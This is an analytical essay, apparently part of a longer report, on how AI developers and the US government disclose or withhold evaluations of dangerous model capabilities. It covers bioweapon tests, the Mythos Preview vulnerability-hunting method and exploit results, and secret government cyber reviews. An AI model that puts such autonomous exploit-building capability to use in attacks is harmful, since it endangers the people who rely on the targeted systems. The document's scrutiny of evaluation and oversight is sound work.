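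Such ratings can be wrong for reasons that no capability test would reveal. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on an August company report. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red teaming, along with a sample of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had published a "very low" risk rating in February, while the filters were still off, and has since revised it to "low". Outsiders could not have caught the mistake and learned of it because the company chose to report it.

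Anthropic reached similar verdicts on later models. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. This wording was milder than in June, when Anthropic called the judgement much less clear than before. The company may have grown more confident, or it may only have changed its phrasing.

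### What Anthropic left out

Some restricted reports at least indicate what they leave out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on the protections the company introduced with Opus 4, is labelled as a redacted version. The company listed three kinds of content that the internal copy covers in more detail, only the first of which concerns public safety: material that could help attackers, proprietary information, and preliminary analyses still subject to refinement.

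The chemical and biological part of the Mythos 5 card has no marked redactions. Anthropic left details out by summarising, so readers have to work out for themselves what is missing. The card doesn't give the number of experts on the red-teaming panels, the scores behind words like "moderate", or how far the experts disagreed, though none of these would help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic also withheld the name of the agent that all five teams chose. Readers lose little without that name, and it might help someone build a weapon.

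None of the outside organisations that contributed gives its own verdict on CB-2 in the card. Deloitte's panel judged the model stronger than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Dyno graded outputs, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped design several of the tests. On the automated AI research threshold, by contrast, Anthropic reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reached conclusions consistent with the company's. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators who see a company's internal results and methods can expose its blind spots. Anthropic doesn't say whether Deloitte saw anything beyond the model.

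### A trial that anyone can check

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They had registered their plan in advance, and their main outcome was the share of people who completed a core sequence of tasks. That share was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% with the internet alone.

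Those percentages fit two groups of 77 and 76 people, in which four people with AI finished and five without. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few finishers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial gave no sign that AI helped novices complete the sequence, but it was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled their chances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

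Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility that AI made success less likely. This estimate doesn't contradict the result they had committed to in advance, because it pools results across the individual tasks, where many more people succeeded. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The researchers made this estimate after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they had committed to.

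If a company had run this trial and published only one sentence about it, it could truthfully have written either that AI gave novices no significant advantage or that the best estimate was a 40% improvement. Readers would take the first as reassurance and the second as a warning, and could not tell that both came from the same 153 people. The published figures show that the trial was too small to settle whether AI helps novices, so readers can ask for a larger one.

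The trial is also a partial check on the 2023 forecast. Two years after Amodei's testimony, novices using the AI models of the day still mostly failed at laboratory work. The trial provides no direct evidence about Mythos 5, a much later model, and no evidence about CB-2, which concerns expert teams. But its participants did physical work, whereas Anthropic's weapons exercises produced written plans, and a convincing plan may leave out most of the difficulty.

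### The STREAM reporting standard

A company can report its tests well without publishing the test questions. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for doing so after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Under the standard, a company should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and scored the test, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance. The company should also report the results with their uncertainty, compare them with human performance, and explain how they affected its conclusion and what result would have changed it.

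The standard was written with automated tests in mind, but most of these questions apply equally well to exercises with people. The table shows how some of them apply to the Mythos 5 card.

| What a reader needs | Automated tests with Dyno | Weapons exercises with people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts or people | Eight attempts per model in each condition | Five teams in one trial, ten chemists in another; size of expert panels not given |
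| Scores and their spread | Charts of individual runs, leaving out RNA runs below the human median | Mostly verbal ratings such as "moderate" |
| Comparison | Earlier models, and 57 people for the RNA task | Three chemists with internet only; no control group reported for the biological trial |
| Result that would count as notable | Fixed benchmarks, stated in the card | None stated |

Anthropic relied heavily on the right-hand column for its CB-2 verdict, both for the signs of danger and for the weaknesses it considered decisive. It could fill most of the column's gaps with numbers as harmless as those from the Hong trial. The scoring guide is harder to disclose safely, because a detailed list of what makes a weapons plan good would itself help someone write one.

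## Claude Mythos Preview: secret briefings and tests on classified networks

Evidence about cyberattacks doesn't have to stay secret for as long as evidence about weapons, because a software flaw stops being dangerous once its maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix, while a weapon design remains dangerous indefinitely. A company that finds such flaws with an AI model can withhold the details at first and publish them later. Anthropic set out to do this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it published a system card for without putting it on general sale.

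Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. According to the card, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and turn them into working attacks, called exploits, without human help. On 7 April the company announced that it didn't plan a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in free usage.

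The plan was to give defenders a head start before other developers had similar models. Some security experts and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) that the world would be safer if every defender had the model. A small group can protect many people, since a fix to Linux helps everyone who installs the fix. But hospitals and town councils also run software that no Glasswing partner will ever look at. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors".

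Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself and automated research under the policy, and judged the risk of catastrophe from these to be low. It therefore withheld the model on grounds that its formal review didn't cover, and the policy has no threshold that outsiders can use to check the decision.

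The April card also discussed CB-2, the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic later changed. Anthropic wrote that on a very literal reading many models already gave "significant help", and that it would probably revise the wording. Because it was considering the change two months before it released Mythos 5, it is somewhat less likely that Mythos 5's results prompted the change.

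### What Anthropic published

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published on the day of the announcement, described Anthropic's tests. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions and wrote a report. To avoid hundreds of reports of the same flaw, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

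The best evidence is the comparison between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

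The newer model couldn't always exploit the flaws it found. For instance, it found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but couldn't build a working exploit for it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks had worried Anthropic most and was a main reason for the limited release.

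Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims about the model. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, so anyone can read the faulty code. But Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws, and more than 99% of them had no fix yet. Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

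Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic inferred that, if this held for the rest, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic's practice was to send reviewers the most severe reports, so the 198 probably weren't a random sample. If the reviewers saw the model's rating before giving their own, that would also have raised the agreement.

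As the other substitute, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some unreleased reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can write a different document that gives the same string. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's owner about the flaw. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August. Once a report is out, anyone can confirm that Anthropic wrote it before publishing the hash. Until then, the hash proves very little, because readers can't tell what kind of document it came from.

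### What officials heard in private

On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos Preview made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. An Anthropic official later confirmed that the company had briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before any outside release, according to The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026).

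If Axios' account is right, Anthropic's private message went further than its public announcement, which says that such abilities could make attacks much more frequent and destructive but gives no date. A forecast for 2026 depends on what the model can do, how soon criminals or hostile states get something similar, whether anyone steals the model, and how fast organisations install fixes. So the published tests can't support the forecast on their own, and the public can't examine whatever else Anthropic told officials.

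According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had reportedly been testing it. Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend banks, power plants and other essential services, but CISA did not have access to the model. In May, Anthropic also briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies, mainly on defending against attacks by advanced models, as reported in Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

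In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on the same day to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide said the briefings covered recent models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had also briefed the White House and several other House and Senate committees that week. OpenAI had taken a different approach from Anthropic's with its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, by releasing it in tiers.

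The aide didn't explain why the briefings were classified, though a company's own test results normally aren't. The secret part may have concerned foreign hackers, or what agencies had learned by using the models. The committee may also have chosen a classified setting so that staff could ask about such things, and much of what the companies said may have been unclassified. The public got one paragraph listing topics, with no findings to compare with Anthropic's published results.

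### The White House's objection to wider access

A few days later the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, which would have brought the total to around 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, attributes the opposition to security concerns and to officials' worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the additional organisations without hindering the government's own use.

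The security concern was that too many people could reach a dangerous tool. It had some basis, because Anthropic was already investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission. The computing concern reflected the government's interest as a customer, since sharing Mythos with more users could leave it with less capacity. Anthropic rejected this concern, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). But according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, officials including the White House AI adviser David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

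Neither side published the details needed to settle the matter, such as how much computing power the NSA used or how the 70 organisations would have secured their access. The objection came more than a month before President Trump signed his order on voluntary government review of new models. By June, Defense One (2026) was reporting that Anthropic had recently extended Glasswing to more companies and to partners in other countries. The administration may have dropped its objection, or the two sides may have agreed on a different list.

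### Two accounts of the tests on classified systems

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a Banking Committee hearing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release. In making that case, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He named his source as General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

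*The Economist* quoted the remark three days later. Tom's Hardware then changed "our classified systems" to the NSA's systems. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes how social media users went further and claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. US agencies had been testing their own systems, and nobody had reported an outside attack.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious version, which NDTV carried in full. The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing, and that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

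| | Senator Warner | The unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | General Rudd, according to Warner | Not given |
| What the model did | "Broke into" systems | Identified vulnerabilities |
| How widely | "Almost all of our classified systems" | "Certain vulnerabilities" in highly sensitive and secret systems |
| What took hours | Breaking in | Finding the flaws |

The official denied only that the hours referred to breaking in, not that anyone broke in, so Warner's account could still be partly right. If the model listed serious flaws in most of the systems during the first afternoon, and testers spent the next two weeks using them to get inside, the official's account would be accurate, and Warner's would be wrong about the speed but right that the systems were breached. If the testers stopped after listing the flaws, the claim that the systems were "broken into" would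 be false.

Warner gave his name and had a plausible source, since his committee oversees the intelligence agencies. But he was passing on a conversation in one sentence to support a law he wanted. The official may have been closer to the tests, but may also have had orders to calm people down. The official's version is somewhat more believable about timing because it distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, a distinction Anthropic's own researchers consider important. It hardly helps establish how many systems were vulnerable, because "certain vulnerabilities" could mean a few or thousands.

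Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said that he should have added caveats and that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". In April, the UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

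More than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders told the government in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If so, the test may have revealed more about the networks than about the model. The signatories had an interest too, since they wanted the administration to lift a June directive that had led Anthropic to shut off its newest models. Their claim is compatible with the Firefox results, which compared Mythos Preview only with an older Anthropic model.

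### What it would take to choose between them

The public record is very thin. Before the Associated Press story, The CyberSec Guru (2026) pointed out in a blog post, *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, that there was no incident report, technical bulletin or independent confirmation of which systems were involved. The Associated Press story added an anonymous summary but no document.

The most useful missing fact is where the model started. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so the testers presumably placed the model inside the network or gave it a copy of the software to study. If they also gave it an ordinary user's password, source code and a map of the network, the test would show much more about what a traitor or spy already inside could do with Mythos than about what a hacker abroad could do.

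The agencies would also have to say what they counted as a break-in. It could have been a flaw that looked exploitable, an exploit that worked on a copy of the system, or access to secret files on the live system. A log of when the model found each flaw and when anyone first used it would quickly resolve the dispute about hours and show how much of the work skilled humans did.

"Almost all" is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems were tested and how the testers chose them. Getting into nine of ten old systems picked because people already worried about them would be unsurprising, while getting into 900 of 1,000 picked at random would reveal a serious national security problem. Even a very high success rate wouldn't show how much the model contributed, because human red teams also get into well-defended networks. To measure that, the agencies would need to compare the team's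 results using Mythos with its results using its usual tools or another company's model.

A full answer would help attackers by showing which systems were weak and how to enter them. But the government could probably disclose the model's starting point, the definition of success and the comparison with other tools without naming any system. It might reasonably keep the success rate secret until technicians had fixed the flaws, although Warner had already suggested a figure close to 100%.

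Later statements give only hints about which account of the June tests is correct. In November 2026, after outages at banks, technology companies and the NSA, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said in an interview that institutions including the NSA had been patching flaws (WOKV, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*). This is consistent with both accounts, because the NSA would have had flaws to patch whether or not anyone had exploited them. Warner said the same day that AI was making it possible to "identify vulnerabilities" at unprecedented speed. His wording is closer to the official's, but he was talking about the outages, so it is probably not a retraction.

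### A supplier the Pentagon had blacklisted

The Defense Department officially considered Anthropic a national-security risk while intelligence agencies, including the department's own NSA, were using Mythos, the company's most powerful model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during the dispute over how the military could use Claude. That label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

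The Pentagon may never have believed its own label. If officials had seriously feared sabotage in Anthropic's software, letting it search secret networks for weaknesses would have been reckless. The origin of the dispute also suggests that the label was meant to pressure the company over contract terms. But the NSA may have judged that it could use the model safely on isolated machines, or it may have obtained an exception. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that such exceptions appear when other agencies refuse to be tied to the outcome of "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

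The NSA's use of Mythos shows that the agency thought the model was worth some political trouble. But an agency with huge networks to defend would want a tool even moderately better than its existing ones, so the NSA's use of the model doesn't show that it broke into almost everything.

Anthropic had reasons to want people to believe the model was powerful. It was fighting the government in court and preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics had already accused it of overhyping its product. Warner's remark was good publicity, and the company lost nothing by declining to comment. It may equally have been unable to comment, if its staff knew about the tests only under secrecy rules. The patched flaws are better evidence of whether Anthropic overhyped the model, because they exist whatever its motives were.

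The administration's restrictions repeatedly conflicted with its needs. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the successor model, because the White House had imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Two months later, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

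## The classified US benchmark and the unpublished review framework

While officials and Anthropic argued over who could use Mythos Preview, the Trump administration was setting up standing reviews of the leading American developers' models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines the models for many kinds of national-security risk under a set of agreements. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA and other agencies separately review the models' cyber abilities, using a classified test and a threshold that the NSA's director sets.

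### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from August 2024, and had renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement describes tests before release, further assessment afterwards, and research. It says developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", which careful red teaming requires. But it doesn't describe this as a requirement, so a company could apparently hand over only the finished product,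 and someone reading a one-line result couldn't tell which version CAISI had tested.

The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". President Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned unclassified testing to CAISI's predecessor and classified testing to other agencies. A company can now apparently sign one agreement with CAISI and have its model tested on classified material as well. Specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force. Its founding members included the NSA, ten Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The task force covers nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

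CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not yet released. The announcement doesn't list the evaluations or mention publishing the results. It also doesn't mention what CAISI can do if testers are worried about a model, beyond encouraging "voluntary product improvements".

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website without giving a reason, according to Rozen's (2026) Reuters report, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The wording survives, partly because NIST had also emailed it to subscribers. A month later, the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited people familiar with the matter, who said White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while they completed the executive order.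 These people said the officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued testing models but no longer published the results.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump called off a first signing of the AI executive order in May, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its wider release. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

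The cut matters because companies work quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners 42 days after its own staff began using an early version. A 30-day review would have fitted into that time, while a 90-day review that began on the first day would have delayed the partners' access by about seven weeks.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of secret tests, to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director,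 the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

"Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold. The order then lets a developer "engage the Federal Government to determine" whether its own model meets the designation, but doesn't name the official who decides. The NSA's director probably makes that decision too, since his agency knows both the test and the threshold.

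Once a model counts as covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get a model early, for instance to look for flaws in their own systems, as the Glasswing companies did with Mythos Preview. The developer and the government choose them together. The 30 days come before the release to partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't specify how long partners have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

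The order covers only cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Any government test of that danger would have to come through CAISI or another agency.

The review is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), "this section" cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because officials keep their powers under other laws. Later that June, for example, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. A company deciding whether to take part therefore has to consider what a displeased government could do by other means. The law firm Ropes & Gray nonetheless considers Section 3 the order's most consequential provision for AI developers (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

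### A developer's route through the review

A start-up with no contacts at the White House might have customers waiting for a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It could read the order, but not the more detailed framework that officials finished in August, because the government hasn't published it.

The start-up must first find out whether the review applies to it. The order doesn't define the threshold, so the company can only guess by comparing its model with larger companies' models on public tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider preparing for the benchmarking process and allowing for the access period in their release plans. The start-up can prepare its paperwork and schedule, but it can't practise for the test because it doesn't know what the test covers.

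The start-up can ask the government to rule on whether its model is covered, even while the model is still in development, but with one model it gets only one answer. A large, experienced developer has an advantage because it can submit a series of versions, learn whether each is covered, and compare the answers with its own internal scores. If it chooses the versions well, each answer roughly halves the range in which the threshold could lie, so five answers would narrow the range to about a thirty-second of its original width.

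Next, the start-up gives the government access to the model. The order protects the start-up fairly well at this step, since access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But it doesn't specify whether agencies test the model with its safeguards on or off. If they test it without safeguards and the start-up plans to sell it with strong filters, the score will overstate what ordinary customers could do with it. The start-up can't know whether the threshold accounts for this.

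The agencies then run the benchmark. The start-up may never learn its score, because "as appropriate" leaves that decision to officials, and they could show a classified score only to an employee with a clearance and a need to know. This would matter most for a borderline model. Suppose the benchmark had 100 tasks and the threshold was 60 correct answers. A model that solves 55% of such tasks on average would have about an 18% chance of reaching 60 in a single run. If officials told the company only that its model was "covered", it wouldn't know that it had scored, say, 61 and could reasonably ask for another run.

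The developer also could not find faulty questions in the classified benchmark. Outsiders can catch mistakes in a public benchmark, such as a wrong answer key or a task that a model can pass with a trick. Only the agencies can inspect this one, so the developer has to trust that they have checked it.

The order gives the start-up no way to appeal a result it disagrees with. Section 5(c) states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. The company could try suing under another law, but it would struggle to show that a label in a voluntary process had caused it legal harm. A cleared employee who saw the result could challenge its classification under Executive Order 13526, the general order on classified information.

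The 30-day deadline is also less firm than it sounds, because it applies only to government access to a model that is already covered. The order sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered. It also sets no date for officials to report their findings, so a serious warning could arrive on the last day or not at all. The start-up could still legally release the model on the day it had planned, but it would be acting against the apparent wishes of agencies that may also be its customers.

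The choice of trusted partners comes last. The order gives no criteria for choosing them and doesn't specify who decides if the start-up and officials disagree. The start-up might want its first customers on the list, while officials might prefer power companies and banks. Officials had already opposed adding about 70 organisations that Anthropic wanted to include for Mythos Preview, when no order gave them a role in the choice.

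The August framework may answer some of these questions. It could set a deadline for replies or an informal way to ask for reconsideration, and a company that had read it would be better placed than the start-up. It probably wouldn't help with the benchmark, which the order itself makes classified.

### The framework of August 2026

Officials met the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

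That week, the White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks and didn't plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. People familiar with the matter also told Politico that the review would cover only top-tier models from US developers and exempt cheaper AI software. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, so the imagined start-up's position is plausible.

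These accounts support the narrow reading of the order, in which the review covers little besides cyberattack. They don't describe what the test involves. Finding a flaw in a program, building a working exploit and breaking into a defended network are different abilities, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed that a model can find flaws without being able to build working exploits. A threshold based on finding flaws would cover many more models than one based on complete attacks.

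Semafor's commentator doubted that officials had much to hide yet. He thought the review's real use is to show the government early what is coming, which could help its own offensive and defensive cyber work. If he is right, that would help explain the lack of an appeal or a reporting date, because an agency that mainly wants to study a model doesn't need to reach a verdict on it. It would also mean that a completed review is weak evidence that a model is safe to sell. The order's text is some evidence against his view, since its stated purpose for choosing trusted partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The review could serve both aims, but outsiders can't tell which one the testers put first without seeing the framework.

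The framework was still confidential on 10 September. Neither the government nor companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether they had taken part in one, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a company launches a model without mentioning a review, the agencies may have tested it and found nothing, tested it and objected, ruled that it wasn't covered, or never seen it. Companies can choose to disclose that they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but his comment doesn't show what the agencies found.

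### The lawsuit over the records

The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the group sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September, complaining of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The defendants are the Treasury and Commerce Departments and the White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology, but not the NSA.

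The government publicly argued at the time that the evaluations could involve classified information and that it had no obligation to volunteer the rest. A White House spokesperson said that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The remark suggests that at least part of the arrangement was unclassified but restricted by choice.

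The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things: the text of the framework, the records identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE appears to be the clearinghouse that the order set up to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Protect Democracy did not ask for any model's test results.

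On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. In a letter and index covering 30 records (60 pages), it claimed that agencies could not reasonably separate out any part for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it came despite the September agreement.

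The index lists the framework as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under the act's Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information; Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret; and Exemption 5, which covers privileged internal papers, such as drafts and advice.

It is hard to see how all three exemptions could cover every line. Exemption 5 normally protects the discussions that lead to a policy, but not the policy once officials adopt it, though the government might argue that this copy was still a draft on 31 July. If officials gave companies the same text in August, it was no longer purely internal, and anything classified in it should have gone only to people with clearances. But officials may have shown the companies a shorter, unclassified version, in which case it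 is unclear why the public can't read that version.

The index also lists a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which includes some discussion of legal authorities. The draft might show whether officials believed they could make the review compulsory and, if so, under what law.

### CAISI after the order, and the Super Intelligence Force

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the order had assigned a new group work CAISI was already doing.

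In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as an office with strong technical staff and little influence. It had about $15 million for the year. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings, even if a company gives it a model with the safeguards removed and it finds something alarming.

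Officials had asked CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. The framework was finished by the start of August, but in November the office still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump told the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another copy of the story, adds that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

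The White House may be getting informal reports simply because it wants to hear about a dangerous model quickly. But it has also promised to keep America ahead in AI and not to burden the industry, so it has reasons to prefer reassuring results. Outside researchers had some chance of noticing a softened conclusion when CAISI published its assessments, but they have none while the results go only to officials.

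On 4 October, President Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director, and the group reports to the President and his chief of staff. Its charter calls for confronting threats from AI while preventing overregulation, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

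President Trump's announcement didn't transfer the benchmark or the framework to the Force. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Treasury, CISA or the Commerce Department, although the order gave all three a part in designing the review. The NSA is better represented, since it belongs to the Pentagon and is one of the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees. If the Force takes over the review, the security agencies will probably gain more control over it.

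Clayton's early statements focused more on what happens after a release than before it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he wants companies to promptly disclose incidents such as AI agents breaking into websites, and that the Force was considering making such reports mandatory. A reporting requirement would be the first compulsory part of an arrangement that has so far been voluntary. It would also provide evidence that a classified benchmark can't, because an actual break-in shows what a model does outside a test. Clayton spoke of "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed, but he didn't promise in those remarks that the public would see the reports.

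The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

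## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

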